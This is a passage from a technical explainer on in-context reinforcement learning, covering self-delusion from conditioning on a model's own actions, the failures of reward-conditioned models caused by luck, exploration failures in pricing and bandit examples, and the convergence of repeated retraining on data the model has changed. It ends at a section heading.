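The two posteriors differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence about $\theta$ from the choice of action. An intervention removes this factor. As Ortega and colleagues write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

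If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the first formula gives zero divided by zero, because the expert never opened the wrong box. The history "box 1, frog" is out of distribution, and the log doesn't determine what the network will output next.

If the expert sometimes errs, the failure is less extreme but can still get worse over time. Suppose again that a shop is equally likely to face a best price of 4 or 6 euros, but demand is partly random. The owners who made the logs knew their market and charged its best price on 90% of days and the other price on the rest. A network trained to copy them is deployed in a 6-euro market and happens to charge 4 on the first day. If it conditions on that price, the odds of a 4-euro market rise from even to nine to one. If the day's sales are three times as probable in a 6-euro market as in a 4-euro one, they cut the odds to three to one, still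 in favour of the wrong market. The network then charges 4 again the next day with probability 0.7.

After ten such days at 4 euros, the network's odds are 59,049 to one for the wrong market, because it treats its own prices as evidence and they outweigh the sales figures. If it treated the prices as interventions, the same sales figures would give odds of 59,049 to one for the right market.

### When the error disappears

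Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the model's input includes the otherwise hidden fact. If the prize's location were written on the boxes, the choice of box would add no information about it. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often identify the task, which limits the problem in practice.

The two calculations also agree if the logging policy had no access to the hidden fact, because $P(a\mid\theta)$ is then the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. In a longer history, each action may depend on everything recorded before it, as long as it doesn't depend on $\theta$ in any other way. Lee and colleagues call a dataset with this property compliant, and their proof that DPT performs posterior sampling assumes it. They also prove that two compliant logging policies that can produce the same histories lead to the same DPT, given unlimited data and a perfect fit.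 Under these conditions, data from random pricing and data from a careful bandit algorithm would train the same model.

DPT therefore avoids self-delusion when a simulator supplies the labels and the logging policy depends only on the history. The label is the best action for a market the network can't observe, but this privileged information does no harm because the label is the prediction target and never enters the history. Wang and colleagues' logging function $f$ depends only on the history, so their ideal rule could ignore how probable the past prices were.

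Other training data can break the condition. An owner may have raised prices before a festival that the sales records don't mention, and a dataset tilted towards optimal actions is built using knowledge of the task. Rawat describes this correlation between choices and unobserved causes of the outcome, called endogeneity, as normal in econometrics. Algorithm Distillation satisfies the condition if the transformer reads the whole learning history. If it reads only a recent stretch, the source algorithm's actions also depend on earlier results that the transformer can't see.

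The log alone isn't enough to determine which calculation is right. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the expert's records would look the same, but the model would be correct to predict the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues stress that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which here means knowing whether the prize was already in place when the player chose a box.

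### Training on the model's own attempts

Their remedy keeps the expert involved during training. The model acts, and the expert, who can see the hidden fact, supplies the action that would have been right. The model's errors in predicting these actions provide what they call a counterfactual training signal. If the model opened box 1 in a thousand rounds of the game, the expert would name box 1 in about half of them and box 2 in the rest, so the model would learn that its opening box 1 is no evidence of where the prize is. DAgger collects its data in the same way, as does Algorithm 1 of Wang and colleagues.

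Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a remedy that needs no expert at the second stage. They built a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 two-way switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The simulated experts knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves. Each record listed the starting positions, the switches the expert flipped and a final marker of success. A small three-layer transformer could learn the ten fixed digits from these records, but not the five random ones.

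In the logs, an expert who touched one of the last five switches always left it in the right position. A model that generates such moves itself should therefore predict that the lock will open, even though it only guessed. The researchers measured this error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true probabilities of success, which is zero when the two agree. They then had the model play, marked its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on the results for another 2,000 steps.

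| Model | Delusion measure | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

For scale, a model that was certain of success would score 1.3863 if the true chance were 25%, and 0.1773 if it were 84%. The second round of training thus removed most of the false confidence, but the model solved hardly any more locks. A player who knew the ten fixed digits could open every lock by trying the 32 settings of the other five switches. The fine-tuned model evidently didn't learn to do this.

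Douglas and colleagues conclude that expert data can teach a model the structure of a task, and that a little of the model's own experience then corrects the delusion. The comparison with random play only weakly supports this, because random flips rarely open a lock with 32,768 possible codes. They also designed the game to produce the error, and their formal analysis covers only a hidden state that matters for a single step. They suggest that the same mechanism operates when a language model guesses the author of a paper and then repeats the guess as fact, but they didn't test this.

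More recent work on hidden causes comes largely from imitation learning for control. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both discuss self-delusion alongside causal confusion. The classic example of causal confusion is a driving system that can see its own dashboard. The brake light is usually on while a driver is braking, so an imitator can learn to brake because the light is on. Once it brakes for any reason, the light comes on and gives it a reason to keep braking. Both represent the problem as a hidden common cause, such as the hazard that made the human driver brake. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise separates the observational distribution in an expert's demonstrations from the interventional distribution that the imitator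 produces.

A hidden cause can also mislead a learner that never takes its own actions as input, which Ortega and colleagues treat as a separate problem. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) gives the example of a steady wind that affects both a quadcopter's position and its heading. An instrumental variable affects one variable and influences another only through it, so an analyst can use it to isolate the first variable's effect on the second. The paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that a hidden influence affects only two successive actions, and considers influences that last for three. Instrumental-variable methods can work from a fixed log, unlike training on the model's own attempts, but they rely on assumptions about how the hidden cause operates.

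### Requesting a result that came from luck

A Decision Transformer takes a requested total reward as input. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing this target is an action, but the model treats it as a fact about how the episode turned out. If only lucky gamblers earned the requested amount in the training data, the model will predict the actions they took, even though requesting that amount doesn't make the gamble any more likely to succeed.

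*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the example of a game with three actions, which the logging policy chose equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average reward to −2.5. The third is also a gamble that loses on average, and it never gives exactly 1.

Take 600 logged rounds. The safe action earned 1 in all 200 of its rounds, and the first gamble earned 1 in about 100 of its 200. A model that receives a request for a reward of 1 imitates those 300 successful rounds, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is

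$$\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot(-2.5)\approx-0.17,$$

although the safe action would have earned exactly what the user requested. A log of 600 million rounds would contain the same proportions. The model never sees the 100 lost gambles when it predicts what successful players did.

Paster and colleagues prove that a reward-conditioned model that fits the log exactly will reliably reach a target if and only if selecting the episodes that reached the target leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. This means that, given the same past states and actions, the next state must have the same distribution in the selected episodes as in the whole log. The gamble fails this test because it always pays in the selected rounds but only half the time in reality. Deterministic games pass because repeating the same actions brings the same result. According to Paster and colleagues, most benchmarks for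 learning from logs were deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

### How often, how random and how much to ask

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, express the requirements as a bound. They consider episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and a model with unlimited data and capacity. Their guarantee has three conditions:

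1. From every starting situation, the logging policy achieves the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in each situation has a usual result, and the chance of any other result is at most $\epsilon$.
3. The target is consistent, so after each reward the software subtracts that reward from the amount still to earn.

The average shortfall from the requested return is then at most

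$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2.$$

If $\epsilon$ is zero and the user requests the best achievable return, the model acts optimally. Otherwise, what matters most is $\epsilon/\alpha$, the ratio of how often chance affects the result to how often logged episodes reach the target. When an outcome is about as rare as these chance events, luck may account for most of its occurrences.

Simple counterexamples show that a little randomness is enough to mislead the model. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the logging policy picks each half the time. If the user requests a reward of 1, the model always picks the second action, because only that action ever produced a 1. Its average reward is then 0.1, which is worse than the logging policy's 0.5. Requesting 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know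 to do so.

In another example, no requested return makes the model reliably choose the better action. That action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the logging policy chose it only 10% of the time. The other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and was chosen the other 90% of the time. A return of 1 therefore came from the better action in 9% of episodes and from a lucky result on the worse action in another 9%. A model asked for a return of 1 picks the two actions equally often and averages 0.5, when always picking the better one would average 0.9. Requesting 0, the only other return in the log, gives a lower average still.

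These examples show that the guarantee doesn't hold without its conditions, though reward conditioning may still work on some problems that violate them. Determinism is also not enough when good episodes are rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of $H$ steps in which reward conditioning needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes to learn a better policy than the logging policy, or ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming, which estimates the value of each action from the values of the situations that follow, needs only a log that covers the individual steps, and it doesn't require a deterministic environment. In their experiments, dynamic programming methods did better on most of the benchmark datasets, but a Decision Transformer did best on a small set of good human demonstrations. None of those benchmark tasks had random dynamics, so the experiments tested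 the effect of the logs' coverage but not the effect of luck.

### Separating choices from luck

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, changes the number that the model receives as its target. It has three stages.

ESPER first trains a neural network to sort the logged episodes into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the player's actions, so that each cluster reflects a way of playing. It penalises clusters that help a second network predict the environment's next state, since such clusters would contain information about luck. The second network learns to improve its predictions, while the first changes the clusters to make those predictions worse. ESPER then calculates each cluster's average return and trains an ordinary Decision Transformer, using that average in place of each episode's actual return.

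In the gambling game, rounds with the same action can share a cluster. Every round where the player takes the first gamble then gets the label −2.5, whether the player wins or loses, and only the safe action matches a request for a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this game and two harder ones. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the log comes from a player who always plays there. In their version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player earns a reward of 1 for building a tile worth 128. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions and deliberately keeps those estimates low. The scores below are the best average rewards over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1.

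| Task | Logged steps | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain because there are two figures for it. According to the paper's text, the Decision Transformer could not average more than 0.2. ESPER did better than either figure. In 2048, using all of the data instead of 5% did not improve the Decision Transformer's results, but it brought ESPER's closer to the requested ones. In the gambling game, versions of ESPER whose clusters revealed more about the environment's random outcomes performed worse, as the theory predicts.

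ESPER requires a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists two other remedies for randomness. The first, Dichotomy of Control, separates hidden variables. The second method conditions on an action's advantage (how much better the action is than the policy's average) instead of the total return.

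*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that part of the problem comes from how the user defines success. Russo proves that when each episode either succeeds or fails, a model that exactly imitates the actions in the successful episodes will succeed at least as often as the policy that generated the log. But the improvement may be tiny. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the log contains both equally often, imitating successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option.

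When rewards vary in size, users often count an episode as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo considers 100 options, one of which reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The others average 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successful episodes shifts the policy towards the reliable option. With a threshold of 0.99, the success rates are 1.5% and about 6%, and imitation shifts the policy towards the volatile options. Raising the threshold therefore improves the policy up to a point and then makes it worse.

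Russo instead proposes scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its return. In the choice between a certain 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, the safe action receives nine times as many success labels as the gamble. A model that imitates the successful episodes chooses the safe action 90% of the time and averages 0.82, compared with 0.1 when the user requests a return of 1. The calculation is exact for unlimited data, but Russo didn't run experiments on trained networks.

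Some recent improvements to reward conditioning address a different weakness and could make this one worse. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to combine the good parts of different episodes. At each step, their method requests the highest return logged from the current situation. In the same example that return is 1, so a model using the method would gamble every time. An ordinary request for 0.9 does better, so their theorem that the method never does worse than ordinary reward conditioning can't hold in that case. They begin their detailed analysis with deterministic environments, for which the method is a better fit.

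### Mistakes that the logged players made later

Asking a model for success can also mislead it about its own future play. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses. If the logged players chose at random, those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of their games, because most of them chose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet after a diamond, this model would choose two more and win every time. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

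Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this gradually. The model starts with a diamond in a third of its games. It wins two thirds of all its games, and half of those wins start with a diamond. One round of retraining therefore raises the share of games that start with a diamond to a half, and the next two rounds raise it to two thirds and then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action some probability and each round imitates the successes exactly.

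The same procedure can correct for luck when the outcome is a win or a loss. In a one-step choice, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example where no request works, the share of the better action rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 99%. For Russo's two nearly equal options, reaching 90% would take about 110 rounds. Each round needs new episodes from the updated policy, because more logs from the original policy would only reproduce the first step.

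Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and then fine-tuned it on its own games in two rounds of 10,000 games each. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. The later rise is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit.

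## When accurate prediction stops exploration

Self-delusion comes from misinterpreting a history. A network can also interpret its history correctly, predict the best action as accurately as the evidence allows, and still never collect the data that would show which action is best. For example, the shop charged 5 euros for thirty days, which never revealed whether it was in a 4-euro market or a 6-euro one. Demand in that example had no randomness, but the same failure can occur when demand is noisy.

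### A price at which two markets look the same

Suppose a shop is equally likely to be in either of two markets. Average daily sales at a price of $p$ euros are $12-2p$ in the first market and $(20-2p)/3$ in the second. In both, actual sales are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of one unit.

| Price | Sales, first market | Revenue | Sales, second market | Revenue |
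|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 4.67 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 3.33 | 16.67 |

The best price is 3 euros in the first market and 5 in the second. As in the earlier shop, a network that minimises squared error charges the average, 4 euros. Sales at that price have the same distribution in both markets, so the network learns nothing from them about which market it is in. For as long as the shop is open, it earns less per day than it would at the best price, by 2 euros in the first market or about 0.67 in the second.

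Some shops that start with uneven odds will get stuck too. If the network gives the first market a probability of 55%, it charges 3.90 euros, a price at which average sales in the two markets differ by only 0.13 units. At a constant price of 3.90, the evidence would take about 340 days to reach twenty to one on average, compared with three or four days at a price of 3. Meanwhile, random variation in sales can push the odds back towards even, which moves the price closer to 4 and makes the next day's sales less informative. With this much noise, the logarithm of the odds typically shrinks by about a fifth a day once the odds are nearly even.

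### Regret that grows every day

Wang and colleagues give the general result in Proposition 4.3. For some pricing problems and some linear bandits (where the reward is a weighted sum of the action's coordinates, with unknown weights), the ideal rule under squared error has regret proportional to $T$, whichever environment it faces. In their pricing example, demand at price $p$ is either $2-p$, for which the best price is 1, or $(4-p)/5$, for which the best price is 2. The rule charges 1.5 forever, which loses 0.25 units of revenue a day in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

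The linear bandit example from Wang and colleagues needs a small correction. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward is the first number in one environment and the second in the other. With $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the labels, the ideal rule plays $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and earns half the maximum. But $(1,1)$ earns the maximum in both environments, so this failure depends on which of several equally good actions were chosen as labels. If actions are limited to a disc of radius 1, as in their experiments, each label is the only best action in its environment and the result holds.

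The idea comes from *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), which studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves applies and who offers a price to one customer at a time. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi call a price "uninformative" if the curves cross there. Their "myopic" seller charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next sale, which is not the same as averaging the two best prices. In the shop above, a myopic seller who thought the two markets equally likely would charge 3.50 and learn from the result. The seller would get stuck if they gave the first market a probability of one quarter, because the most profitable price for the next day would then be 4, which is uninformative.

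Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs always converge, but under the myopic policy they may converge to a point where the seller never finds out which demand curve is right. If a policy only chooses prices at which the two curves' predicted chances of a sale differ by at least a fixed amount, beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. The paper also gives two modified myopic policies whose total expected loss, relative to a seller who knows the demand curve, stays below a constant no matter how many customers arrive.

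A seller who stops learning isn't always making a mistake. Harrison and colleagues cite a 1984 result by McLennan that if the seller values future profits less than present ones, prices can converge to the uninformative price even under the optimal policy. That seller has weighed the cost of an experiment against its benefit. Squared error on the best price doesn't include this tradeoff, because it has no term for what the seller would learn from a price.

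### Sampling a price instead of averaging

The ideal answer depends on how training scores errors. Wang and colleagues show that absolute error leads to the median of the possible best actions, not their average, and that cross-entropy leads to posterior sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct action, so it suits a menu of separate actions. If the menu is 3, 4 and 5 euros, the ideal probabilities on the first day are 50%, 0% and 50%, because 4 euros is not the best price in either market.

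A shop that samples from these probabilities charges either 3 or 5, and at both prices average sales in the two markets differ by 1.33 units. A wrong guess loses 8 euros in the first market or 2.67 in the second, so the expected loss on the first day is twice that of charging 4. But however long the shop stays open, it spends at most about 2.5 days at the wrong price on average. Within about ten days, it will have lost less on average in either market than a shop that charges 4.

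Lee and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why DPT explores although its training doesn't reward exploration. In bandits with five options, sampling from DPT's output gave regret comparable to that of standard exploration algorithms. They also bound regret in Markov decision processes, assuming that the network fits its training distribution exactly and that the tasks it is used on resemble those in training. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, expected regret is at most of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors, so average regret per episode tends to zero as $K$ grows.

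Always choosing the action most likely to be best can stop exploration. Suppose a shop knows what one price earns, and another price has a 40% chance of being better. The known price is more likely to be best, so the shop chooses it every day and never learns what the other earns. If the shop instead samples from these probabilities, it tries the other price on 40% of days until the results show which is better. Sampling also works for a continuous price if an engineer divides the range into steps, but a network that outputs a single number provides no probabilities to sample from.

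### Whether small errors can do the exploring

Wang and colleagues saw no linear regret in their experiments, even with networks that output a single number. They suggest that a trained network behaves like the ideal rule plus some noise, and that the noise varies the actions enough to identify the environment. For $k$ possible environments, Proposition 4.4 gives the bound

$$\text{Regret}\le O\!\left(\Delta_{\text{Exploit}}\,T+\frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{Explore}}}\right),$$

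where the $O(\cdot)$ also hides factors logarithmic in $T$. $\Delta_{\text{Exploit}}$ is the most expected reward per step that the network gives up compared with the ideal rule. $\Delta_{\text{Explore}}$ is the least information that its action provides for telling the true environment from any other, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose the shop's network misses the ideal price by $e$ euros, up or down at random. The misses cost at most $2e^2$ euros a day and provide at least $\tfrac89e^2$ of information on average. With misses of 10 cents, the cost is at most 2 cents a day, but $\log k/\Delta_{\text{Explore}}$ is about 78. With misses of 50 cents, this ratio falls to about 3, but the cost rises to as much as 50 cents a day. Small errors therefore cost little but reveal the market slowly. If an engineer knew the number of days $T$ and could set $e$ accordingly, the bound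 would grow roughly with the square root of $T$.

The proposition's weak point is its assumption of a minimum amount of information after every possible history. Wang and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a linear bandit, adding fresh random noise of up to one unit to each coordinate of its actions. Because rewards in that example are linear, symmetric noise doesn't lower them on average. By contrast, a trained transformer that outputs a price makes the same error every time it reads the same history, and its prices may all be too high or all be too low.

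If the network always charges 10 cents too much, it charges 4.10 at even odds and begins to learn. But as its probability for the first market falls from 100% to 0%, its price rises from 3.10 to 5.10, and unless the price jumps, it must equal 4 at some point. That happens at a probability of 55%, so the error moves the uninformative belief but doesn't remove it. To escape reliably, the network needs either real randomness or a rule that skips prices near 4. Wang and colleagues mention one such remedy, taking a random action with a small probability.

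Their pricing networks may have kept learning for a simpler reason. In those tests, six features of the market changed at random every day. The uninformative price, where two demand curves cross, would usually change with them, so a network was unlikely to charge it day after day.

### Do trained networks sample from a posterior?

The regret guarantee for DPT relies on a perfect fit, so it matters whether real networks come close. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet and tests whether trained four-layer transformers meet them on bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits.

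The first condition requires that two histories containing the same evidence lead to the same action probabilities. In an ordinary bandit, the evidence is how often each option was tried and its total reward, so the order of events does not matter. To change histories while preserving this evidence, the researchers either sorted the interactions by reward or replaced each option's rewards with its average reward plus random noise that sums to zero.

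The second condition is that action probabilities must form a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If $D_n$ is a history of $n$ interactions and the model extends it by $m$ steps using its own predictions, then for every action $a$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\big]=\pi(a\mid D_n).$$

A shopkeeper who thinks a price has a 50% chance of being the best one may revise that estimate to 70% or 30% after tomorrow's sales. But if the shopkeeper already expects tomorrow's estimate to be 60% on average, today's estimate should be 60% too.

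DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so it can't generate these continuations, and Chen and colleagues added two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns from runs of Thompson sampling to predict the next action and reward. Each test of the first condition compared 5,000 histories with their altered versions, and each martingale test used 5,000 continuations of one starting history. The null hypothesis was that the average change in every action's probability is zero. The table shows how many tests rejected this hypothesis at the 0.05 significance level.

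| Condition | DPT | DPT′ | GDPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, same probabilities | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| Martingale | not testable | 80 of 80 | 78 of 80 |

The largest p-value for DPT was 0.00023, and many were below $10^{-100}$. GDPT's two exceptions had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, both in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

These numbers leave little doubt that the networks aren't exact posterior samplers, but they don't measure how far off the networks are. In one test with sorted histories of 50 interactions, the p-value was $2.88\times10^{-112}$. With 5,000 pairs, this corresponds to an average shift about a third as large as the spread of the paired differences, so the shift is tiny if those differences are all tiny. The altered histories are also out of distribution. Fifty random rewards practically never arrive in ascending order, and the replacement noise has about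 twice the standard deviation of the real noise. A perfect posterior sampler would ignore both changes, but a network trained on a finite log has had no examples that would teach it to ignore them.

The martingale result for DPT′ is harder to interpret, because its reward labels always come from the best option. Before any data arrive, the best of five options with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an expected reward of 0.83, while an option picked at random has 0.5. DPT′ then conditions on its simulated rewards as if they were ordinary observations, which resembles self-delusion and can violate the martingale condition even if the network fits its labels perfectly. GDPT's labels don't have this problem, so its 78 rejections are better evidence.

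Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order explains the failures. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of interactions could not affect the output, then repeated the tests with normally distributed rewards. Sorting no longer made any difference, but every reward-replacement test and every martingale test still rejected the null hypothesis.

Despite these violations, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. Posterior sampling is one way to explore well, but a network can have low regret without it. Wang and colleagues found that their transformer beat exact posterior sampling over 100 steps in a small bandit problem, apparently because it explored less at the start. DPT's theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to a trained network, whose regret has to be measured.

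### Logs that give the answer away

A model is more likely to stop exploring when its training log already favours the best action. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on such logs and tested it on datasets it had not collected itself. It behaved like an algorithm that avoids actions for which it has little data. This caution helps when the data come from an expert, but a model that must collect its own data needs to try those actions.

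*In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) uses a "tricky" training set to provoke the problem in three-option bandits. At each step, the logging policy took the best option with probability 0.8 and otherwise followed randomly drawn probabilities. Rewards had a low variance of 0.1, and the episodes were long. In the "ideal" comparison set, the weight on the best option was 0.2 and the variance ranged from 0.1 to 1.

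A single action in the tricky log identifies the best option with a probability of about 87%, even without its reward. A network can therefore reach a low training loss largely by predicting the option that appears most often. In use, the first action is a guess, so the same strategy can lead to self-delusion. Yang and Chen describe the result as learning to exploit the wrong action, although they didn't test for self-delusion separately.

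Their remedy, the Prediction-Powered Transformer (PPT), adds a second network that estimates every option's average reward. The policy network reads these estimates, and its training loss at each step becomes

$$-\log\pi(a^*)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\hat\mu(a)-\mu(a)\big)^2,$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward, $\hat\mu(a)$ is the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second term favours options that the second network misjudges. If that network is as accurate as the history allows, its expected squared error equals the remaining uncertainty about the option, so the bonus encourages the policy to try uncertain options.

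Yang and Chen tested both designs on 1,000 new bandits at each of several noise levels. As the noise increased, DPT's regret rose faster than PPT's, but PPT's advantage faded at high noise levels. The difference was small after training on the ideal set and larger after training on the tricky one. With $\lambda=0$, PPT behaved much like DPT, which suggests that the gain came from the bonus and not from the extra input. Yang and Chen plot these gains but give no table of values.

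For models trained on the tricky set, the experiment also introduces self-generated histories and an environment shift (rewards noisier than any in training) at the same time. A test at the training variance of 0.1 would help separate the two effects.

The bonus also has drawbacks. Suppose a network is 80% sure of one option and 10% sure of each of two others, with remaining variances of 0.001 for the first and 0.01 for the other two. At $\lambda=200$, which is within the range Yang and Chen recommend, the loss is lowest when the network takes its preferred option only 38% of the time. They report that very large values of $\lambda$ can destabilise training. PPT also roughly doubles the computation in training and use. It needs the true average rewards during training, although averages estimated from the log worked about as well in a preliminary test. Yang and Chen don't regard PPT as a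 complete solution and recommend modelling the uncertainty at each step directly.

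## Theory of repeated retraining on data the model has changed

A pricing network that stops exploring leaves some prices out of the shop's records, so a new version trained on those records has no data on them. Retraining can also go wrong when the records cover every price, because customers may change their behavior in response to the model. Each version then learns from a market that the previous version changed.

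### A platform that promotes a video

Suppose a video platform chooses a promotion level $\theta$. If viewers' interest in the video is $z$, the payoff is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, where the second term is the cost of promotion. Promotion also raises viewers' interest, which averages $10 + 0.25\theta$. The platform doesn't know this, so it measures interest at the current level and picks the level that would be best if interest stayed the same, which is $\theta = z$.

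The platform starts with no promotion, measures an average interest of 10, and sets the level to 10. Interest rises to 12.5, so the next level is 12.5, then 13.125, and the sequence settles at 13.33. Average interest at that level is also 13.33, so the model is performatively stable. Its payoff is about 88.9. But when interest is allowed to respond to the level, the payoff at level $\theta$ is $10\theta - 0.25\theta^2$, which peaks at a level of 20 with a payoff of 100.

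More data collected at 13.33 would not reveal this. An analyst who used those data to evaluate a level of 20 would predict a payoff of 66.7, which is 22.2 lower than the current one. But changing the level to 20 would also raise interest from 13.33 to 15, which would add 33.3 to the payoff. Retraining accounts for the first effect, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, but not the second, which they call steering.

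If the response coefficient is $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.25, each round multiplies the distance from the stable level by $\varepsilon$. Retraining therefore diverges if the coefficient exceeds 1. At 1.2, the levels are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, rising until the platform has no more places to promote the video. If promotion annoys viewers, the coefficient is negative. The levels still settle at −0.5, but at −1 they alternate between 10 and 0.

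Even in that last case, 5 is a stable level, since $10 - 5 = 5$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the general point to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed in 1954 that at least one public forecast will come true if outcomes are bounded and respond continuously to the forecast. Repeated retraining needs stronger conditions to reach such a forecast.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants to give such conditions for a model that is retrained exactly, on unlimited data, in every round.

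- **Sensitivity** $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance.
- **Smoothness** $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can change. If a data point or the weights move by some distance, the gradient moves by at most $\beta$ times that distance.
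- **Strong convexity** $m$ requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere, at least as much as a bowl of the form $\tfrac{m}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Equivalently, if one subtracts that bowl from the loss, what remains must still be convex, meaning that it never curves downwards.

If $\varepsilon < m/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\ \le\ \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{m}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert.$$

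The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If they start a distance of 1 apart, the data they induce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gradients differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss has upward curvature of at least $m$, its minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/m$. When that ratio is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together.

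For the video platform, the loss is the negative payoff, $\theta^2/2-\theta z$, so $m$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the ratio is 0.25. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance, which matches the bound exactly.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is violated. Without strong convexity, even a tiny response of the data to the model can prevent convergence. For example, suppose the loss is $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is $0.001\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, the outcome is 0.001, so the loss on those data is lowest at $\theta = -1$. After the model is retrained to −1, the outcome becomes −0.001, and the loss is lowest at 1 again. Retraining therefore keeps alternating between −1 and 1, although the outcome changes by only 0.002 each time.

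Retraining can converge to a model with a poor payoff. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/m$ apart. For promotion levels between 0 and 30, this bound is 15, and the true distance is 6.67. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one. Suppose nobody is interested in the video without promotion, and average interest is $0.75\theta$. The payoff is then $0.25\theta^2$, which rises with promotion. Yet each round of retraining cuts the promotion level by a quarter, and the theorem guarantees that it approaches zero, where the payoff is lowest.

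### Why the theorem doesn't cover transformers

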